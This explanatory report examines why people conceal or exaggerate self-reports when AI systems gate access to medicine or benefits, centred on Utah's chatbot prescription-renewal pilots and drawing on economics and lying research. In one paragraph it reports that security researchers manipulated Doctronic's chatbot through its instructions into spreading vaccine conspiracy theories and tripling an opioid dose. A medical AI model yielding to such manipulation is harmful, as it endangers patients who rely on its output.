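# How people withhold or shade self-reports when an AI system controls access to medicine, benefits or services

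## How an automated gate uses what people say about themselves

Patients in Utah who have run out of refills for an antidepressant may soon be able to renew the prescription through a chatbot. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, has the state's permission to run one. The chatbot will ask about the patient's symptoms, whether the drug is working and whether the patient has had suicidal thoughts. If the answers raise no concern, the renewal goes to the pharmacy. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts has to wait while the request goes to a clinician.

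This is an example of an automated gate, a decision point run wholly or partly by software that grants, refuses or refers a request for something a person needs. Other gates help to decide who gets an appointment, a welfare benefit or a place to live. They commonly rely on self-report, which is what a person says about their own condition, behaviour or circumstances, rather than what a record or test shows. The person answering also has stakes in the answer, meaning something to gain or lose through it, such as a refill, a job, money or liberty.

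People have a reason to answer inaccurately when their answers affect their access. Concealment means deliberately leaving out or denying something true that could block access, as when a patient who has suicidal thoughts answers "no" to a question about them. Exaggeration means overstating or inventing something that helps a person qualify. For example, a patient whose antidepressant has stopped working might tell a chatbot that it works well because the service accepts only stable patients. Both are strategic misreporting when the person intends to change the gate's decision. A patient who forgets a side effect, or never recognised it as one, gives the software the same wrong answer as a patient who hides it, but is neither concealing nor exaggerating.

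### The steps of a renewal request

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily lift certain rules so that a company can test an AI product under state supervision. In January 2026 the state announced its first such test for prescriptions in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The company, Doctronic, runs a free health chatbot and a telehealth service with human physicians. The terms of its pilot are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the heading.

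Under that agreement, the patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard for identity checks. This also stops one person from using several accounts to collect multiple refills. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to the verified identity. Next, the system queries Surescripts, a national network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician.

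The chatbot then conducts an eight-part interview. It confirms the drug, the dose and how often the patient takes it. It asks what condition the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed new side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, and recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had any laboratory tests the treatment requires.

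The software compares all of this with clinical guidelines. If the renewal fits them, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, labeled as AI-generated. Otherwise the software escalates the case to a human. The agreement describes the triggers in general terms: a case outside the guidelines, complexity above a preset threshold, conflicting information, or signs that the medicine may be causing complications. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

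The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, contraceptives, and common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short-course antibiotics. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a treatment plan. The service cost $4 at launch, according to Lindell's *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills*. By July 2026 it was free, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), which also says the service uses geolocation to check that the patient is in Utah.

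Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

### Legion Health's narrower version

Legion's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs. Hart counted 15 eligible medicines and reported a price of $19 a month in *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists most of the medicines, including sertraline, fluoxetine, bupropion, trazodone and mirtazapine. The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and any drug that needs new lab work or heart monitoring before it can be safely renewed.

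Hart reported that the service also excludes patients who have recently changed drug or dose, or who have had a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Those who qualify must see a healthcare provider after every ten refills or six months, whichever comes first.

Legion's escalation triggers are much more specific than Doctronic's. TechRepublic lists signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, signs of mania or hypomania (its milder form), pregnancy-related changes, severe adverse effects, worsening symptoms, and identity or prescription mismatches. All of these except the mismatches depend on the patient disclosing something. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours.

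The review schedule resembles Doctronic's but adds passing thresholds. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must check each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the physician and the software must agree more than 98% of the time. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed retrospectively, with a threshold of 99%. After that, requests are sampled at random each month.

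### What the gate can check

Verification means checking an answer against a source the person does not control. Both pilots do some verification. The table sorts the main inputs by what evidence, if any, supports them.

| What the gate needs to know | Where the information comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Who the patient is | An identity check | Verified |
| Whether a clinician prescribed the drug, and at what dose | A photograph of the bottle or label; for Doctronic, Surescripts as well | Verified, though a photograph alone is weaker because the patient supplies it |
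| Which other prescription drugs the patient has | The patient's account; for Doctronic, the fill history as well | Partly verified |
| Supplements, non-prescription drugs and allergies | The patient's account | Patient's word |
| Whether the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and side effects | The patient's account | Patient's word |
| New diagnoses, recent hospital stays and pregnancy | The patient's account | Patient's word, as far as the published descriptions show |
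| Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and signs of mania | The patient's account | Patient's word |

The verified inputs mostly concern the past. They establish that the patient exists and that a clinician once judged the drug suitable for them. Whether the drug is still suitable depends largely on the lower rows of the table. A pharmacy record can show a changed dose, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that it only shows which prescriptions were filled. A new diagnosis may be missing from the record, and the patient may not volunteer it.

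Doctronic also screens for drug interactions and allergies with First Data Bank, a commercial drug database. The database provides information about medicines but not about the patient, so the screening can't check a herbal supplement that the patient leaves out.

### How concealment produces missed cases

Sensitivity and specificity are two standard measures of how well a screening question works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the question catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. A false negative is a true case that the question clears. At a renewal gate, this is someone who got a refill when they should have gone to a clinician.

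Concealment lowers a screening question's sensitivity. In an invented example, 1,000 patients ask for a renewal and 50 of them have suicidal thoughts. If everyone answered honestly, the question would catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag 19 of the other 950, giving a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. If 40% of the 45 conceal their thoughts, the question catches 27 people, sensitivity falls to 54%, and false negatives rise from 5 to 23. In general, if a question has sensitivity *s* under honest answering, and a share *c* of the people it would have caught conceal, its sensitivity in use is *s* × (1 − *c*).

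The question and the software were the same in both cases. The operator would see escalations drop from 64 to 46 and could easily take that as a sign of healthier patients or better software. A physician reviewing the 23 missed cases would probably approve them too, because the physician reads the same answers. This is one limit of using physician agreement to measure safety.

When a gate admits people based on need, exaggeration lowers its specificity. For example, if a programme admits only people with severe symptoms, those who overstate mild symptoms become false positives.

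### The fear that patients will manipulate the system

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that a screening chat could miss something because the chatbot may not ask the right question, the patient may not recognise a side effect, or some patients may say whatever speeds up the refill. Kious accepted that patients mislead human clinicians too and that much of psychiatry depends on self-report, but a clinician also notices what a patient avoids saying and how the patient comes across. Kious also worried that a chatbot may make it easier for people to adjust their answers until they get the result they want.

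Doctronic's agreement only partly addresses that last worry, about repeated attempts. It requires one verified identity per account, which prevents a patient from starting again as someone else. It also requires the system to log every decision point and to escalate when it detects conflicting information. But it sets out no rule for comparing a patient's answers with their earlier ones, so how hard it is to try again with a different answer depends on how Doctronic has built the software.

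Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, told Hart that every form of remote care carries risk and that no one answer from a patient is enough to release a refill. He pointed to the limits on drugs and patients, the safety screens, the pharmacists and the option to escalate. His reply is fair about the prescription itself, since a person cannot get the chatbot to prescribe a first course of sertraline and the narrow drug list limits the harm a wrong answer can do. The safeguards help less with suicidal thoughts, because the screens depend on what the patient discloses and a pharmacist who receives the renewal has no particular reason to know what the patient left out.

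Security researchers have manipulated Doctronic's chatbot in a different way, by attacking the software's instructions. Hart reported that within weeks of the launch they had pushed it into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories and tripling a patient's opioid dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged an outside report of such weaknesses on its public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and noted hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. But protecting the software's instructions does little to stop patients from concealing information, because a patient who conceals needs no technical skill and, apart from the false answer, uses the system exactly as its designers intended.

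The strongest official opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called on the state in April 2026 to suspend the Doctronic pilot at once. The board objected on other grounds, saying that Utah had not consulted it and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

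### Status and results as of December 2026

Of the two pilots, only Doctronic has results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the figures the state published in May 2026 for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, given the information the AI had gathered.

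The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but it could also lower sensitivity. Readers could not detect such a drop from the published figures, which don't count the true cases among approved patients.

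These numbers are small and come from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes a lighter second phase than the agreement does, with checks on 10% of cases instead of all of them. The original term was 12 months from October 2025, and the agreement allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

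According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, about three months after launch the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The absence of reports is mildly reassuring about the drugs on the list. It is little evidence that people answered honestly, because the state would learn of a harm caused by a concealed answer only if somebody connected the two.

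Legion has no results because it has not started. Hart expected a launch in April 2026, when the company had only a waiting list. On 2 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that Legion had raised the money and still planned to launch by the end of the year.

Utah has added two more companies, Nolla and August AI, to its experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). August AI is moving into refills for chronic disease, and Nolla into initial prescriptions for acne (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*). Initial prescriptions lack one of the firmer checks in the table above, because the pharmacy record has no earlier fill of the drug.

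No pilot has published how often its users conceal information. Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepts and denies, how often physicians agree, and any complaints or adverse outcomes it learns of. Legion's reporting duties are much the same. Neither has to report a comparison of patients' answers with an independent source, so both pilots could finish and meet every reporting duty without showing how often patients conceal information.

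### Embarrassment and access

People misreport for two main reasons. One is to avoid embarrassment or disapproval, which is called social desirability bias and can happen whether or not anything material depends on the answer. The other is to protect their access to what the gate controls. A patient who hides suicidal thoughts from the refill chatbot may have either motive or both, and the "no" looks the same in each case.

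Shame and eligibility rules can push a person's answers in opposite directions. A man with moderate depression might be asked in an anonymous health survey how bad his mood has been. Nothing depends on his answer, but he says he has been fine because he finds low mood shameful. Later he applies for a disability benefit that goes only to people with severe depression, and the form has the same question. Now he has a reason to describe his mood as worse than it is. If he still feels ashamed, his answer depends on which motive is stronger.

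Legion's gate serves stable patients, so there the same man would have a material reason to understate. Wanting access can therefore push people's answers in either direction, depending on the gate's rule, while embarrassment usually pushes them towards the answer that sounds more respectable.

Whether people withhold information out of shame or out of fear of losing access affects which remedies help. More privacy may help a patient who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts, but it offers much less to one who would discuss them freely but expects an honest answer to hold up the prescription. The reason for withholding also affects which evidence applies. A study in which nothing depends on the answers can measure embarrassment, but it cannot show what people would hide to keep a medicine.

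## Why an applicant would withhold or shade an answer

Embarrassment and access are two of several things a person might weigh before answering a gate's question. A true answer can bring other trouble, such as an unwanted hospital stay, and a false one has risks of its own. All of these considerations fit into one inequality. A person conceals when:

(a_c − a_h)V + R + e > pS + H + m

The left side is what the person expects to gain by concealing, and the right side is what they expect it to cost.

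| Term | Meaning | Example at a refill gate |
|---|---|---|
| a_c | Chance of access after concealing | The chance that denying suicidal thoughts releases the refill |
| a_h | Chance of access after an honest answer | The chance of still getting the refill after admitting them |
| V | Value of access | Staying on the drug and avoiding the effects of stopping |
| R | Other losses from disclosure | An unwanted hospital stay or a note in the medical record |
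| e | Embarrassment avoided | Not having to admit the thoughts to anyone |
| p | Chance of getting caught | A clinician spots a conflict with an earlier record |
| S | Cost of getting caught | Losing the use of the service |
| H | Expected harm from an unsafe approval | Staying on a drug that has stopped working |
| m | Discomfort of lying | Guilt, or worry about looking dishonest |

S covers only further penalties, because a_c already includes the chance that a check blocks the refill. Including the lost refill in S would count it twice.

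A hypothetical patient has suicidal thoughts and wants to renew an antidepressant. She values the refill at 100 points. She thinks she has a 95% chance of getting it if she denies the thoughts and a 40% chance if she admits them, so concealing them is worth 55 points in access. She also fears that admitting them could put her in hospital (20 points) and would find it embarrassing (10), which brings the total in favour of concealing to 85. Against concealing, she weighs a 5% chance of getting caught, which would lose her 100 points (5 on average), some worry that the drug no longer suits her (10), and her dislike of lying (30). These add up to 45, so she conceals the thoughts.

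Now suppose she learns that everyone who answers "yes" gets a same-day call from a clinician, who renews most of their prescriptions. Her estimate of a_h rises to 90% and her fear of hospital falls to 5 points. Concealing is now worth 20 points against the same 45, so she tells the truth, even though her symptoms, the drug and the software haven't changed.

Her beliefs changed, and every term in the inequality is a belief or a preference of the person answering. A patient who does not know how soon a clinician will look at an escalated request may treat escalation as a refusal. A patient who feels well on a drug may put H near zero even if the real danger is high. Mistaken beliefs can also make people more honest, for example when someone assumes that the chatbot can see their whole medical history and so overestimates p.

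Few people would do this arithmetic, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the points. The inequality is more useful for predicting which way a change will push people. It also covers exaggeration, if a_c stands for the chance of access after overstating. Some terms may then change sign. For example, a claimant who overstates a mental illness may take on embarrassment instead of avoiding it, which makes e negative.

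### Why a better screen does little about concealment

Suppose 60 of 1,000 refill requests come from people with a disqualifying symptom, and the screen catches 95% of those who report honestly. It misses an average of 3 of the 60 if nobody conceals the symptom, and 31.5 if half do.

Raising the screen's sensitivity to 99% cuts the number of misses to 30.3, because the improvement applies only to the 30 people who told the truth. Even a perfect screen would miss the other 30. With the original screen, lowering the share who conceal from a half to a quarter would cut misses to about 17.

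A more sensitive screen could even make matters slightly worse. It reduces the chance that an honest reporter passes, so a_h falls, which makes concealing more attractive. If two more of the 60 patients concealed as a result, misses would rise to 32.3, erasing the improvement.

### When the gate has only the person's word

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The sender can reveal more when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof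 that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

A hypothetical benefit programme shows why exact self-reports become unreliable. Claimants' needs range from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. The programme is meant to pay each person exactly what they need, but each claimant wants 10 more. If it took exact figures at face value, everyone would add 10, and the programme would soon stop treating their figures as accurate.

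A cruder question can still work. The programme asks only whether a claimant's need is below or above 30 and pays each group its average need, which is 15 or 65. A claimant whose need is exactly 30 would like 40. Both payments are 25 away from that, so neither answer is better for them. Claimants with lower needs do better by truthfully answering "below", and those with higher needs do better by truthfully answering "above". But if claimants wanted 25 more than their need, no dividing line would give people on both sides a reason to answer truthfully, and the programme would learn nothing from their answers.

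The conflict is often starker at a refill gate. If every patient wants the refill regardless of symptoms, and a false answer carries no penalty, they all give whichever answer gets the refill approved. A shared concern for safety brings the two sides closer. A patient who would want someone to stop an unsafe renewal has a large H and a reason to answer truthfully even when nobody can check.

Unlike the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, real applicants may fear getting caught or dislike lying. The model's receiver understands the sender's motives and discounts the message accordingly. A screening rule that accepts every "no" as true makes no such adjustment, so patients can keep getting past it with false answers.

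### What changes when the gate can check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts where it costs money to verify the truth. In one version, a person buys insurance against a loss that only they can observe. The insurer can learn the exact loss if someone pays to verify it. Before the loss occurs, the two agree on which claims will be checked and how much each claim will pay.

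Townsend showed that the payment must be the same for every unchecked answer, because people would otherwise give whichever one paid the most. The best contracts in his basic model therefore require checks on large claims and pay nothing for small ones, like an insurance policy with a deductible.

The refill gate scrutinizes patients who answer "yes" to symptoms, though they gain nothing from that answer, and releases the drug to those who answer "no" without checking whether it is true. A gate built on Townsend's principle would instead verify some of the "no" answers, because those are the ones that get patients the drug. Utah's physician reviews don't verify them, because they rely on the same answers.

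The system could check "no" answers at random instead of verifying every one. Townsend showed that random checks can do better than checking every claim of a given kind, because the threat of a check can keep people honest while most claims go through without the expense. If the penalty for getting caught were severe enough, the chance of a check could fall almost to zero.

A patient's situation differs from this model in two main ways. Patients do not negotiate the terms of access in advance, and many do not know them. More importantly, no test, at any price, detects suicidal thoughts without error. Threatening a harsh penalty is also much harder to defend when the check can be wrong and the penalty is the loss of a medicine.

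In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) considered a different limit on lying, in which the messages a person can send depend on what is true of that person. The Utah pilots fit this description because they verify the prescription but not the symptoms.

Under the revelation principle, theorists need to consider only rules under which people answer truthfully, because those rules can achieve anything that other rules can. The principle can fail when people can stretch the truth only by a limited amount, and Green and Laffont worked out when it still holds in that setting.

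Suppose a housing programme should admit people with moderate or severe need and turn away those with mild need, but everyone wants a place. Each applicant can make their need look one level worse, so mild need can pass as moderate and moderate need as severe. If the programme admits everyone who shows moderate or severe need, applicants with mild need will overstate it and get in. If it admits only those who show severe need, applicants with moderate need will overstate it and get in, but those with mild need cannot.

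The stricter rule admits exactly the right people only because some of them exaggerate. No rule under which everyone tells the truth could achieve the same result. The stricter rule is also unfair to an honest applicant with moderate need, who loses a place to someone with the same need who exaggerates.

In practice, applicants can usually fake evidence, but doing so takes some effort or risk. An old pill bottle might support a false claim about a current dose, though there is some risk of a mismatch. Kartik (2008) noted in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that the literature Green and Laffont began has generally treated the cost of misrepresentation as either zero or infinite. Most of the terms on the right side of the inequality lie between those extremes.

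### Applicants who respond to a known rule

Computer scientists came to the problem while designing classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who can change their own details before the classifier sees them. The Contestant knows the rule and how much each change would reduce their payoff. A rejection is worth −1 and an acceptance +1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected makes a change only if it reduces their payoff by less than 2. The Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original details.

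Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books. The school can allow for the cost of such changes when it sets its bar. If it wants children from homes with 100 books, and knows that parents would buy up to 50 more to win a place, it can require 150. For a broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come very close to the best accuracy possible against such behaviour.

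Raising the bar works when applicants must buy more books to clear it, because more books cost more money. Typing "no" takes no more effort than typing "yes", so a system that relies on self-reports has no equivalent bar to raise. Only the risk of getting caught, the fear of harm or the discomfort of lying can keep an applicant from answering falsely.

Unlike the Contestant, who sees the published rule, a patient may have only a rough idea of which answers cause trouble. Patients may learn more over time. Hardt and colleagues warned that the details of a secret classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. They also defined gaming as something "not dishonest or against the rules", such as when parents buy books to game a classifier and do own the books they report. Concealment doesn't fit that definition, because the patient has given a false answer.

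Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, added verification to this kind of model, which brings it closer to the pS term. In their example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or can inflate a self-reported figure for assets, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1. An applicant whom the lender catches loses that and pays a penalty of 1, so getting caught costs 2 in all. (Here the cost of getting caught includes the lost acceptance, which the inequality above puts into a_c.)

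If the chance of detection is 5%, faking the assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant fakes them. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20%, where both routes cost 0.6.

A patient with suicidal thoughts has no credential they could earn to qualify honestly. If the only alternative to lying is going without, lying is worthwhile until the expected loss from it reaches 1, the full value of acceptance. By the same formula, the chance of detection needed to deter the lie doubles from 20% to 40%. Audits that keep loan applicants honest could therefore fail with people who have no honest way to qualify.

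Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also showed that an applicant responds only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. A 10% chance of losing 10 points deters as much as a 1% chance of losing 100. But these policies affect honest people differently, because audits sometimes flag them by mistake. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. The result assumes that applicants know the audit policy before they act. Patients mostly have to guess, so the number of people an AI system deters may not match how often it checks.

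### The discomfort of lying

Many people stay honest even when a lie would benefit them and nobody could detect it. If the risk of getting caught were the only restraint, they would all lie. This is the main objection to the view that people decide whether to lie by weighing the gain against that risk.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, participants roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for a higher one. Researchers cannot tell who lied, so they compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

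On a scale where 0 is what honest reporting would earn and 1 is what everyone would earn by claiming the maximum, the average across studies was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a game that pays up to $1, they would earn about 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for honest reporting. People also told partial lies. With a six-sided die, they reported the second-best number more often than chance would produce.

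None of these games involved an AI gate, but they isolate the m term unusually well. A die roll is not embarrassing, reporting it falsely does not endanger the participant's health, and the researchers excluded studies with audits. With R, e, p and H all close to zero, participants mainly had to weigh the money against the discomfort of lying, and for many the discomfort was greater.

Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out where this discomfort comes from. In one, participants drew from an urn with a high-paying and a low-paying outcome. When the chance of a high-paying draw rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. Someone who reports the high-paying outcome looks less suspicious when that outcome is common, whereas a person's own dislike of lying should not depend on how common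 it is.

In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could find out the true result, and participants overstated significantly less. Only explanations that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest were consistent with all the tests.

The urn result is worrying for symptom screening. In the refill example, 940 of 1,000 patients truthfully report no disqualifying symptom, so a patient who falsely answers "no" doesn't look dishonest. If the laboratory finding carries over, the part of m that comes from wanting to look honest would be weakest for rare symptoms. A chatbot might weaken it further if people care less about how they look to software, but that would also reduce e, the embarrassment they avoid by concealing. The first effect encourages concealment and the second discourages it, so we can't predict from theory alone whether people will be franker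 with a machine.

Kartik modeled people who lose something by lying but gain from looking better than they are. Almost every sender in his model inflates their claim, and the receiver expects this and marks claims down, so an honest sender would appear worse than they are. If a benefits system discounts claims of severe need, a_h depends partly on how much other claimants exaggerate. Even a claimant who dislikes lying may overstate their need just to receive what their true condition warrants.

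*The Truth About Lies*, a second large review, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, makes people look less honest. It covered 565 experiments, including games in which one participant can mislead another and tests that participants mark themselves. About half of the participants lied in three of the four kinds of task, and about 30% lied in the fourth, coin flips. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 4 counts as a liar but claims less than the maximum payout. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and about 77% of the experiments used student samples.

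The coin flip is the closest match to a yes-or-no screening question, since a person has to either lie outright or tell the truth. A screen can fail badly even when most people are honest. If 30% of the 60 patients in the refill example concealed the truth, the screen would miss 18 of them instead of 3, though 30% shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how many patients do this.

Adding m to the inequality answers the objection, but if m can take any value, the inequality can explain any behaviour after the fact. Researchers can test the inequality only if they hold m steady and change something else, such as the stakes.

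Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether people lie more when they stand to gain more. Abeler and colleagues found that people lied hardly any more when the potential gain rose from a few cents to $50. If each person's discomfort with lying were fixed, the larger gain should have led more of them to lie. Perhaps the discomfort grows with the gain, as some economists assume. But Gerlach and colleagues did find that dishonesty depended on the size of the reward. $50 is also a small sum compared with a job, a home or a medicine that someone relies on, and these experiments can't show whether a dislike of lying would still restrain people with that much at stake.

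## What people hide when the truth could cost them access, work or liberty

Soldiers, pilots and transplant patients can lose work or access to treatment by answering a health question truthfully. Researchers have studied all three groups, along with people who hide suicidal thoughts from a doctor or therapist. These people were talking to human clinicians or filling in forms, and no AI system controlled their access. How well the findings apply to a refill chatbot depends on how closely each setting resembles one.

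### What patients keep from their doctors anyway

Patients withhold information even when no formal decision depends on it. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 US adults online whether they had avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. Among 2,011 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, 81.1% had withheld at least one. Among 2,499 people aged 50 or over from a survey panel, 61.4% had.

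In both samples, people most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice (45.7% and 31.4%). Some also hid information similar to what Doctronic asks for in its refill interview. In the two samples, 22.5% and 17.6% had hidden that they were not taking a prescription as instructed, and 15.5% and 10.4% had deliberately not mentioned a medicine.

These percentages are hard to convert into a rate for a single screening question. They are percentages of the whole sample, including people who always take their pills as directed and have nothing to hide, so they understate how common concealment is among those with something to hide. But they also cover a lifetime of appointments, which makes them too high for any one visit.

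Respondents picked their reasons from a list. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, followed by not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour was, and then embarrassment. About a third of the time, people did not want the information in their medical record.

A chatbot would remove one common reason for withholding information, not wanting to take up more of the clinician's time (45.2% and 35.9%). It might also make people less afraid of a lecture. It would not reassure people who worry about a record, because Doctronic's system has to log every decision point.

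Levy and colleagues acknowledged that people may have thought of these reasons afterwards, and that people who mislead a doctor may also underreport doing so in a survey. They found that people in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something. If the same is true when an AI system controls refills, the patients who most need escalation would be more likely to withhold information.

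### Inferring concealment from a gap

People could admit to concealment in the Levy survey because the admission had no consequences for them. Someone who has just hidden a symptom during a real screening has no reason to confess it, so researchers compare the person's answer with something else and look for a gap. Each of the three usual comparisons can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything to protect their access.

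| Method | What researchers compare | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparison | Answers on a named form and answers on an unnamed one | Different people filled in the two forms; some overstated or answered carelessly when anonymous; people felt embarrassed but feared no consequences |
| Biomarker | Reported behaviour and a blood or urine test | The person forgot; the question and the test cover different periods; the test was wrong |
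| Later outcome | An earlier answer and a later accident, attempt or death | The person's condition changed after the answer; the person had not recognised the problem |

A medical record can replace the biomarker, but it may contain a mistake or a diagnosis that the patient never heard about.

### Soldiers who answered with and without their names

American troops must fill in a Post-Deployment Health Assessment within the 30 days before they return home. It includes questions about depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts, and the answers go into the soldier's medical record. According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, soldiers worried that a diagnosis could hurt their careers. Many also believed that a positive result would delay their journey home, although the Army never had such a policy.

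Christopher Warner, an Army colonel, and eight colleagues invited 2,500 soldiers from a brigade about to leave Iraq to also answer the same mental health questions on an anonymous form. Of those, 1,712 agreed.

| Soldiers reporting | Routine form | Anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Symptoms that met the criteria for depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Concern about conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% |

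The gap between anonymous answers and those on the routine form was wider for more serious problems. Soldiers reported family conflict about 1.6 times as often when they were anonymous, and suicidal thoughts almost four times as often. If the anonymous answers were accurate and the two groups were alike, roughly three in four soldiers with suicidal thoughts concealed them on the routine form.

Because one form was anonymous, Warner's team could not match a soldier's two sets of answers. The volunteers may also have been more troubled than the soldiers who declined, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Even if none of the 788 who declined had suicidal thoughts, the rate among all 2,500 would be about 3.2%, still more than twice the rate on the routine form. About a fifth of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering the routine form honestly.

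Soldiers who put their names on a form risk both shame and practical consequences, and Warner's comparison cannot separate the two. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) comes closer. The researchers handed out named and anonymous forms alternately to 611 British military personnel in Iraq. They promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care, so a truthful answer should have had no practical consequences on either form.

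Even so, answers indicated probable PTSD in 4.8% of the anonymous group and 1.7% of the named group. For common mental disorders, the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People in the named group were also less likely to agree that getting help would be too embarrassing or would make them look weak, but the two groups were about equally likely to say it would affect their careers. This pattern looks more like social desirability bias than a calculation about consequences, and it suggests that shame explains part of the American gap too. The evidence is thin, because only 20 people in the whole study had probable PTSD, and some participants may not have believed the promise of confidentiality.

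*Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) compared US service members' answers on a pre-deployment form with their medical records. Among those deployed to Afghanistan, 465 had completed the form and had a mental health diagnosis from the previous year. Only 224 (48.2%) answered "yes" when asked on the form whether they had sought counselling or care for their mental health in that year.

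Few of those who did not disclose their care are likely to have forgotten it within a year, but some may have received the diagnosis during a visit about something else and honestly answered "no". The sample also includes only people who deployed, so it leaves out anyone who disclosed their care and had to stay behind. The true rate of disclosure was therefore probably higher than 48%.

Like the soldiers who filled out the named form, refill patients in both Utah pilots give answers that are tied to their identity. But the soldiers had not asked for care, whereas refill patients have already seen a clinician and been prescribed medication for their illness. That should make depression less embarrassing to admit, but it may not help much with suicidal thoughts, which the patient may never have mentioned to anyone.

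### Transplant patients and a blood test for alcohol

Doctors who treat alcohol-related liver disease need to know whether a patient is drinking, before and after a transplant. More than 90% of US transplant centres now use a blood test for phosphatidylethanol (PEth), which forms in red blood cells only when alcohol is present. *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation* (2025) reports that PEth has a half-life of about 28 days, so the test can detect drinking over several weeks.

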